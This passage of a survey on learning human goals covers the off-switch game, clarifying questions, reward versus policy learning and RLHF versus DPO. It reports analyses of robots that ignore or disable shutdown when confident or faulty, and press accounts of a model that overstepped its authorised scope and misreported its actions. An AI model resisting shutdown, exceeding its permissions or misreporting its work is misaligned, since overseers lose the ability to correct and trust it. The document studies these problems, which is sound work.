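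A robot that underestimates how much its owner's tastes change makes worse mistakes the longer it has known the owner. If the owner switches to coffee after 30 orders for tea, a robot that assumes a fixed taste would keep bringing tea for another month, because it needs as many orders for coffee to cancel out the old ones. The check with the first ten orders wouldn't catch this mistake either, because it tests each order separately, and orders for tea and coffee both make sense by themselves.

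### The off-switch game

An order to stop is the one people most need a machine to obey. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot built to help a person would let that person switch it off. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

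*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell in which a robot considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The robot believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0, so asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

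Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A confident robot still benefits from waiting, but by less. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5.

Other problems can easily outweigh such a small benefit. Neth notes that the robot might mishear Alice's answer. In the second example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the robot confuses yes and no more than about 1.2% of the time, compared with 31% in the first example. Neth also argues that a robot might not value learning at all, for instance if its designers made it especially averse to bad outcomes and it gives extra weight to the risk of misleading evidence.

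People's mistakes reduce the benefit too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose an action is worth either 1 or −1, and the person chooses with beta = 2, so they approve a good action with probability 0.88 and a bad one with probability 0.12. If q is the robot's probability that the action is good, then

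value of acting at once = 2q − 1

value of waiting = 0.88q − 0.12(1 − q) = q − 0.12

Waiting is better than acting only while q is below 0.88, so the robot defers to the person until it rates its own judgement as more reliable than theirs.

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the machine has. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Each combination is equally likely:

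| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person does best by allowing the code only on the new version, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs code for the old version without asking and waits only with code for the new one, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, so the person is better off in this case when the assistant sometimes acts without asking. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can sometimes make the assistant defer less.

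### Confident in the wrong model

The main objection to relying on uncertainty is that a robot may stop deferring when it is confident and wrong. In the example with values of 1 and −1, suppose the robot is 95% sure that its actions are good, but only half of them are. It acts without asking and earns 0 on average, whereas waiting for the person's approval would have earned 0.38. The robot can't detect the error that makes the person's approval valuable.

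Carey shows that a robot's uncertainty doesn't help if it is about the wrong thing. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50 because θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the person knows θ. In 10% of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus, so the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it prefers the risky action either way and ignores any order to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. This is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than everything the person could gain in the others.

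If a separate, hard-coded rule makes the robot shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. This earns 0.9 on average, but the advantage disappears if the faulty robot can take a route on which the shutdown command doesn't work. Carey therefore calls for a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, and for a robot that has no incentive to avoid it.

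A related objection, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that a robot with other sources of information about the person's goal may do better to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this dispute with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain only about the colour, so it would use advice about that but not about whether to make paperclips.

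Some defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that a machine with a sound way of learning people's goals will stop deferring only once it knows those goals and no longer needs correction. But if the learning method is unsound, the machine stops deferring when people most need to correct it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to preserve its off switch, but only if the uncertainty is well founded and the machine correctly models people as its source of information.

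### When to ask

A robot that receives an odd order can also ask about it, which helps when people take more care over the answer than they took over the order. If the owner in the tea example has a fixed taste, bringing tea is worth 0.88. If asking "Are you sure you want coffee?" would always reveal the truth, the robot could get 1 instead, so the question is worth asking if the owner's lost time and annoyance amount to less than 0.12. But if the owner answers no more reliably than they order, asking gains nothing, because a second "coffee" would only bring the odds back to even, and so no answer would give the robot a reason to prefer coffee.

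Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this kind of calculation to assistants based on language models. Their system, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. A language model suggests several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. For each possible question, the system simulates the user's answers and estimates how much better its response would be after each answer.
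3. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading and answering the question.
4. It estimates the value of responding immediately, including the chance that the user will correct a wrong response.
5. It asks only if asking has the higher value.

The researchers first tested REVOIR on 2,000 ambiguous questions. They compared it with assistants that answered directly, reasoned step by step about whether to ask, were fine-tuned to ask, or asked in order to reduce their uncertainty. When the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, REVOIR was more accurate than all the versions that reasoned step by step. The uncertainty-reducing methods were almost as accurate, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. An assistant doesn't need to reduce its uncertainty about what the user means if every possible meaning calls for the same answer.

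When users could correct the assistant afterwards, REVOIR relied more on corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. It was the only method that adapted this way in a comparison using a small Llama model. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason didn't reliably help. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions and apparently used the extra reasoning to improve its answer based on its interpretation of the request.

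The second test used cooking tasks in a simulated home, where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of users to learn from, it satisfied 58.8% of those users' preferences and 56.0% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Without the examples, REVOIR's results fell to 51.5% and 49.5%, about the same as the assistant that always asked, but with one-eleventh of the questions.

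A language model played the user in both tests. In the first, human reviewers agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Real users may give vaguer answers, change their minds or get tired of questions. Even the best version of REVOIR left more than 40% of the cooking preferences unmet.

### Should a very capable machine follow instructions?

The more a machine can do, the more it matters whether its designers want it to follow instructions or to act on the preferences it infers. The strongest reason to aim for instruction-following is that people can then correct a machine that has misunderstood their goals. A machine that treats some orders as errors may treat the correction as one too, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no amount of behaviour can show which orders were errors without further assumptions. It is also much easier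 to check whether a machine kept to clear limits than whether it understood what people value.

The argument for acting on inferred preferences is that orders leave more unspecified as tasks get larger. "Cut the company's costs" leaves open nearly all the important decisions, including whom to dismiss and which safety checks to keep. A machine that follows only the words will make those decisions without considering what the person wants. Orders can also come from a toddler, or from someone who would regret the order if they understood its effects. In such cases, an obedient machine loses the benefit of acting on inferred preferences, which Milli and colleagues call the autonomy advantage. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

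A designer can combine obedience and inference by letting the machine infer what an order leaves open, but not override a stated limit or an order to stop. If someone asks for the red tin, the machine may work out which one they mean. If they ask for coffee, it may ask whether they would prefer tea, but it may not make the substitution itself. This approach gives worse results when the limit itself is a mistake, but it reduces the damage from the machine's errors about people's goals and keeps people able to correct those errors.

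Recent systems don't yet reliably keep to such limits. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October 2026 after internal tests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the standard for staying within its scope and authorisation. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and tried to use outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that in simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes went beyond the stated scope even after identifying the action as out of bounds in its reasoning.

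These press accounts give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra and don't show that it was acting on an inferred preference. They do suggest why limits are hard to train, since a model that learns to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a "trade-off" between respecting boundaries and persisting.

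The model also sometimes misreported what it had done. Such misreporting would undermine any form of human supervision, since a person who doesn't know the machine has crossed a limit has no reason to switch it off.

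## Learning a policy or a reward from commands: comparisons and tests

A machine can learn either a policy or a reward function from commands paired with behaviour. Luketina and colleagues treat these as separate lines of research in their survey. Experiments that compare the two often also change something else, such as how much practice each learner gets, so the details of each comparison matter.

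### Commands in unfamiliar houses

A learned reward is supposed to carry over to new places better than a policy does. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts. About half were navigation tasks ("go to X") and the rest were pick-and-place tasks ("move X to Y"). The agent saw its surroundings as four small images, one for each direction, with the objects already labelled.

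Their method extends maximum-entropy IRL by giving the reward network, which is shared across all tasks, the command as an extra input. For each training task, the learner compares the visits in ten demonstrations with those it calculates from a full map of the house, and adjusts the rewards to bring the two closer. The reward depends on the view rather than the coordinates, so the machine can apply it in a house it has never mapped.

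The rival policy had nearly the same network as the reward learner and learned by imitation. Its training data were better in one way, because they gave the exact optimal action probabilities instead of ten sample routes. Fu and colleagues also tried an adversarial method, which trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses its output as a reward. As an upper limit, they fitted a network directly to the true reward. The table shows the percentage of tasks each method completed.

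| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Adversarial reward, exact planning | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| Inferred reward, exact planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Inferred reward, trial and error | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Inferred reward, trial and error with hints | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| Reward fitted to the true one, exact planning | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
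| Reward fitted to the true one, trial and error | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Reward fitted to the true one, trial and error with hints | 54.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 |

In the most commonly quoted result, the learned reward led to success on 36.4% of tasks in new houses, compared with 8.5% for the imitated policy. This supports the argument for rewards, but the machine using the learned reward could plan afresh in each house with a perfect map, while the imitated policy had to act immediately on what it had learned elsewhere. The imitated policy also did badly on its own training tasks, so the change of house doesn't fully explain its low success rate.

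Without the map, the agent had to learn each task by trial and error, and the advantage disappeared. Most of that loss was due to exploration, since even the reward fitted to the true one reached only 9.2%. An agent that starts by moving at random almost never finds the goal. Fu and colleagues then added hints, calculated from the map, about how promising each position was. With these hints, the agent did well on the fitted reward but improved little on the inferred one. Fu and colleagues suggest that inferred rewards contain small spurious bumps, which a perfect planner ignores because the reward at the goal is much larger. A learner that has not yet found the goal follows the bumps instead.

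All the demonstrations were sampled from a computed optimal policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about human errors, such as forgetting where the cup was or taking a familiar route out of habit. It shows that a reward can transfer better than a policy when the demonstrations are flawless and the computation needed for planning is ignored. Fu and colleagues accept that a policy may still be better where time or safety prevents a robot from practising in a new place.

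### Learning what a finished task looks like

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) asked people for even less in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. Their method, AGILE, needs only examples of finished tasks paired with instructions, such as a picture of a red circle directly above a blue square. One network learns to tell these examples apart from the situations the agent reaches, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the network puts the probability that the task is finished above one half.

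Once the agent becomes competent, this puts its successes into the training data as examples of failure. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discarded the 75% of the agent's situations that looked most like successes and treated only the rest as failures. With this correction, the agent carried out 99.5% of the 990 instructions in a small grid world. It needed more than 100,000 examples to reach that level, and with 8,000 it carried out about 60%.

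They then changed the physics by making every red square immovable. The agent's success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%, although nearly all of these tasks were still possible. They froze the reward network and let the agent practise on the altered tasks, and its success rose to 69.3%. The old reward could therefore teach new behaviour without new examples from people, but the agent regained only 38% of the success it had lost. The experiment did not include a policy learned by imitation for comparison.

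A harder task used words such as "circle" or "L-shape", which millions of arrangements could satisfy. The researchers judged the results by eye because nobody had written a reward for this task. The agent built the right shape in 92% of trials with four blocks but only 24% with eight, where blocks of another colour got in the way.

### Instructions that people wrote

Both of those studies used commands from a formal grammar. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2021) instead used human-written directions, averaging 29 words, for routes through 90 real buildings. A trial succeeded if the agent stopped within three metres of the right place. None of the reward learners had a perfect map for planning, so they all had to learn by trial and error.

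| Method | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated policy | 44.5% | 30.0% |
| Fu and colleagues' method, adapted to trial and error | 35.9% | 21.6% |
| AGILE | 23.1% | 25.3% |
| Zhou and Small's method without generated instructions | 44.9% | 30.8% |
| Zhou and Small's full method | 53.0% | 35.7% |
| Full method plus practice in the new buildings | – | 49.1% |

Here imitation beat both earlier reward methods. Zhou and Small's basic version, which learns a reward and a policy together, did not do notably better than imitation. Their method improved when they added a second network that writes instructions for routes. This network wrote extra instructions for the experts' routes and described the agent's own attempts after the fact, much as hindsight relabelling does for scores.

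These generated instructions could also distort the reward. When Zhou and Small used them only to label the agent's attempts as good examples, success in familiar buildings fell to 42.7%. The reward network had learned to recognise the style of a generated instruction, and gave a high score to whatever the agent did under it. Success rose to 50.4% when they also added generated instructions to the experts' routes. The instructions then appeared among both good and bad examples, so the network could no longer use their style to identify the good ones.

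The largest improvement, from 35.7% to 49.1%, required no new human data. The agent moved through the new buildings with a policy that ignored instructions, described 15,000 of its routes, and trained on those routes and descriptions. An imitator could train on the same data, but Zhou and Small did not report that comparison, so the gain may come from practice in the buildings rather than from the reward. Their data also don't show how people err in their behaviour, because the dataset's makers sampled the routes and people wrote only the directions.

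### Large pretrained robot models

The networks in these studies started with little or no knowledge of houses or English. Today's robot models start with far more. The 2025 review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* reports that most of them still learn by supervised training on images, language and actions. Pretraining might have closed the gap by giving policies the general knowledge that earlier ones lacked.

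In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenVLA, an open model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They compared supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations with reinforcement learning on a simulated pick-and-place task, then changed one feature of the task at a time. Reinforcement learning did much better when objects started in new positions or moved during the task, moderately better with unfamiliar objects and wordings, and about the same with unfamiliar tables and textures.

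This pattern makes sense if practice mainly teaches a robot to recover from its own mistakes. But the reward came from the simulator, which had exact information about whether the object was in place. The study therefore shows the value of practising with a correct reward, but not how well an inferred one would work. Practice also takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues' main runs took about 42 hours on one high-end processor, and *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the choice between the two methods as a trade-off between the resources needed for training and robustness. *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that updating the whole network with reinforcement learning could make the model worse, while alternating reinforcement learning with supervised learning improved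 success on unseen tasks.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the original question because it learns the reward from people. It starts from 15 to 20 tasks with about five demonstrations each, plus a large public collection of robot recordings. A network takes a video and an instruction and predicts how far the task has progressed. The target is 0.5 halfway through a successful demonstration and 0 for a video paired with the wrong instruction. Successful recordings contain no failures, so the researchers make some by playing part of a video backwards. If a recording has ten frames and they reverse it after the sixth, the targets rise to 0.6 and then fall through 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, as though the robot had picked up a cup and dropped it.

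To learn a new task, the robot needs only a description and practice, though in the experiments a human supervisor also signalled each success. Zhang and colleagues report that the method did twice as well as the alternatives in simulation and improved pretrained two-armed policies fivefold on real robots. The progress targets also assume that people move closer to completing the task in every second of a demonstration. If a demonstrator stops to scratch an ear, the network learns to count that as progress.

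Other researchers have replaced some of the human evidence with scores from a pretrained model. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control*, use a fixed vision-language model, which takes images and text. The model describes what changed after each of the robot's actions, then scores that description against the instruction from 0 to 3. In simulated households, it almost never credited a failed attempt, and its scores trained better policies than methods that only compare images with text. *Large Reward Models* (2026) also uses such scores in supervised learning, giving more weight to recorded steps that made progress. This beat plain supervised tuning on all four real tasks. A learned reward can improve imitation without trial and error, so learning a policy and learning a reward are not entirely separate approaches.

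### The same question for language models

Developers of language models face this choice whenever they have human comparisons. They can use RLHF, in which the model is trained to maximise a learned reward, or they can adjust the model directly to make preferred answers more likely. The best-known direct method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), from 2023.

In theory, learning a reward first gains nothing over learning a policy directly. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four. The Bradley-Terry formula then puts A's reward 1.10 above B's. Reinforcement learning that balances reward against variety gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward), so the model writes A 75% of the time. The direct method treats the log-probability of each answer as its reward, fits the same formula and also arrives at 75%. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025)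 prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods agree in general if training is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

Training a model on its own attempts still works better. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise posts in two ways, using the same human comparisons, starting model and training algorithm. In the first, the model trained directly on the human comparisons. In the second, it wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and it trained on the best and the worst. The second approach won by 10 to 12 percentage points with GPT-4o as the judge, whether the researchers used all the human comparisons or only a fraction.

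They then tested possible explanations:

- **Fresh samples carry extra information.** They can't add any about people, because the labels come from a reward model that saw only the original comparisons.
- **Practice keeps the model closer to its starting point.** Both versions had the same penalty for drifting away, and the gap remained.
- **Extra samples make the training problem easier to solve.** Nearly tripling the number of posts for practice barely helped.
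- **Reward models can use more varied data.** Practice still improved on direct training when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries.
- **Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers.** They do, but they were already more accurate on familiar ones, and this explanation doesn't say why.

They favour the explanation that judging is simpler than producing. To score routes through a maze, a network needs the locations of the goal and the walls, but to choose the steps it needs the right direction at every junction. Treating the direct method's log-probabilities as a reward doesn't avoid this harder problem, because the score of each word has to allow for everything that might follow it, which makes it a kind of value. When a simple reward explains the comparisons, a reward model can learn it from limited data, and practice then turns it into a policy.

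If this is right, the advantage should vanish where judging is as hard as producing. For two-word summaries, it shrank to about 1 point. It vanished when the researchers replaced human preferences with a score that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference text. A network can predict that score only if it knows the reference, in which case it could also write the reference out. Extra direct training still raised the score slightly, so the models had not already reached their maximum score.

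These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the theory. But they cover only one kind of task, and the theory also predicts that the gap will close with enough data, which the experiments showed no sign of. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) applies a related result to robots. When experts do a task in different ways, the shortfall from imitating them is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, while the shortfall from learning to judge is inversely proportional to the amount itself. A hundred times as much data would cut the first by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100.

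Later work suggests that the size of the benefit depends on the task. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy ranked summaries about as well as one of equal size. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a policy with 1.7 billion parameters improved when the reward model had 32 billion, but training a reward model of the policy's own size brought no gain over prompting it. Checking a mathematical answer may take nearly as much skill as finding one. *Aletheia* (2026) compares training on fixed data with training on fresh samples for models that check computer code. The gap between the two methods fell from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 at 14 billion. A middle course is to collect new comparisons from the updated model every round. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reviews studies in which this worked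 much better than using DPO once on old comparisons.

Comparing the two approaches can't show whether the human model is right, because both use the same one. Swamy and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry formula poorly describes the pooled preferences of many evaluators. Suppose one evaluator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting reward gives all three answers the same score, and a policy trained directly under the formula likewise learns no preference among them.

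### The same command in a changed house

To distinguish the approaches, a test must give each learner the same recordings and the same chance to practise. The published tests of transfer are by Fu and colleagues, who changed the house, and Bahdanau and colleagues, who changed the physics, but neither group let an imitated policy practise too.

A fairer test, proposed here rather than taken from a published study, would train both kinds of learner on the same commands and demonstrations and then move the furniture. Half of the learners of each kind would be tested immediately. The other half would first make 1,000 attempts in the new layout. The reward learners would score their attempts with their frozen reward, and the policy learners would relabel theirs with descriptions of what they had done. The test would measure how much of the success lost after the move each kind of learner regains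 with this practice. For AGILE, that share was 38%.

If rewards capture the meaning of a command better than policies do, the reward learner should recover more than the policy learner from the same number of attempts. If practice matters instead, the two should recover about equally. An assistance-game robot should behave like the reward learner until the new layout makes a command ambiguous. For example, some of Fu and colleagues' houses had two beds. A robot that can ask which bed the person means should do better there, even if the experimenter lowers its score for each question.

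Some of the layouts should separate things that always appeared together in training. If every fruit bowl in training stood in a kitchen, the reward learner may have learned to reward kitchens. Practice would then make it better at reaching a kitchen even when the bowl is in another room.

### Outcomes due to luck

Paster and colleagues' gambling tasks show that a policy trained on outcomes can learn to choose actions that succeeded only by luck. The recorded gambles didn't reflect any person's goal, so the tasks can't show what a reward learner would infer about people. The design below, which uses invented numbers, is a proposed way to test this.

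Experimenters tell people to "bring the cups quickly". Carrying everything on one tray is quick, but the tray tips 80% of the time. Making two trips is slower but always works. In 1,000 attempts, people make two trips 900 times and use the tray 100 times, which produces 20 quick deliveries and 80 spills. The experimenters record how often each machine spills the cups and what reward it infers.

| Learner | What it does when told "quickly" | Spills |
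|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on descriptions of the outcome | Always uses the tray, since every quick delivery came from it | 80% |
| Policy trained on the order people received | Copies people and uses the tray 10% of the time | 8% |
| Reward learner that knows the odds | Always makes two trips | 0% |
| Reward learner that treats outcomes as chosen | Always makes two trips | 0% |

An assistance-game robot that is given the odds should match the third row, because people's caution shows that they did not mean "quickly" regardless of the risk.

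The last two rows look identical, so the test has to examine the reward. The last learner saw four times as many spills as quick deliveries, so it infers that people prefer a spill to a quick delivery by ln 4, or 1.39. The error would show if the experimenters blocked the second trip and supplied a tray that never tips by accident, because the robot would then choose to drop the cups rather than deliver them.

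### Known payoffs and a planted bias

Researchers have often given people a known goal, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did with their delivery game. Ghosal and colleagues also made the controls deliberately awkward, but this mostly added noise. To tell the frameworks apart, an experimenter needs people to err consistently in one direction. The next design is also a proposal, and its figures are invented.

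People earn 3 points for ordering tea and 2 for coffee. One group gets a blank order form, and 90% choose tea. The other gets a form with coffee already ticked, and only 40% change it to tea. Each machine learns from one group's orders and then serves drinks to people with the same payoffs. Its score is the average number of points these people receive.

| Learner | Blank form | Coffee already ticked |
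|---|---|---|
| Policy that copies the orders | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Reward learner that assumes random errors | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Reward learner that knows how strongly a ticked box sways people | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The reward learner does better than imitation when errors are random, but worse once the bias affects most people. It then infers that people like coffee and serves only coffee, whereas imitation still copies the 40% of orders that were right. An assistance-game robot that treats each order as a deliberate message should do as badly as the ordinary reward learner, unless it also accounts for the form. Varying the strength of the bias would show where the ranking flips. In this example, it flips at the point where half of the people choose coffee.

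The points have to matter to participants, because otherwise a person who leaves the form unchanged may just not care about the payoff. Experimenters can check this by raising the payoffs and seeing whether more people change the order.

### Commands and demonstrations that disagree

Before comparing words with actions, an experimenter should check that a machine uses the words at all. In a kitchen with one cup and one sink, a policy can put the cup in the sink without using the command. *LA4VLA* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether current robot policies learn what instructions mean or rely mainly on visual input. To test rewards, Zhang and colleagues paired every video with every instruction for 17 unseen tasks and checked that only matching pairs scored high. The equivalent test for a policy is to give several commands in the same scene and see whether its behaviour changes.

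The conflict test is also a proposal. An experimenter secretly assigns each person a place for a cup, either the sink or the counter, and pays them if the machine puts it there. The person gives one command and one demonstration. Some people misread a label, so only 90% of the commands are right. People give the demonstrations with a joystick whose reliability the experimenter can adjust. The relevant cases are those in which the person says "sink" but moves the cup to the counter.

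| Learner | Joystick right 70% of the time | Joystick right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that follows the command | Sink | Sink |
| Reward learner that uses only the demonstration | Counter | Counter |
| Assistance-game robot that weighs both | Sink (probability 0.79) | Counter (probability 0.68) |

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. For the poor joystick, this gives 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79. Changing the joystick's reliability should not affect the first two machines, while the third should change its answer when the joystick becomes more than 90% reliable.

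The third robot can do this only if it knows how reliable each signal is. If the experimenter told it that a poor joystick was good, it would choose the counter and be right only 21% of the time, while the simple command follower would be right 79%. The same disagreement over how far to trust a signal arises when a new order conflicts with a person's past orders, but in this experiment the experimenter knows the right answer and can score every robot against it.
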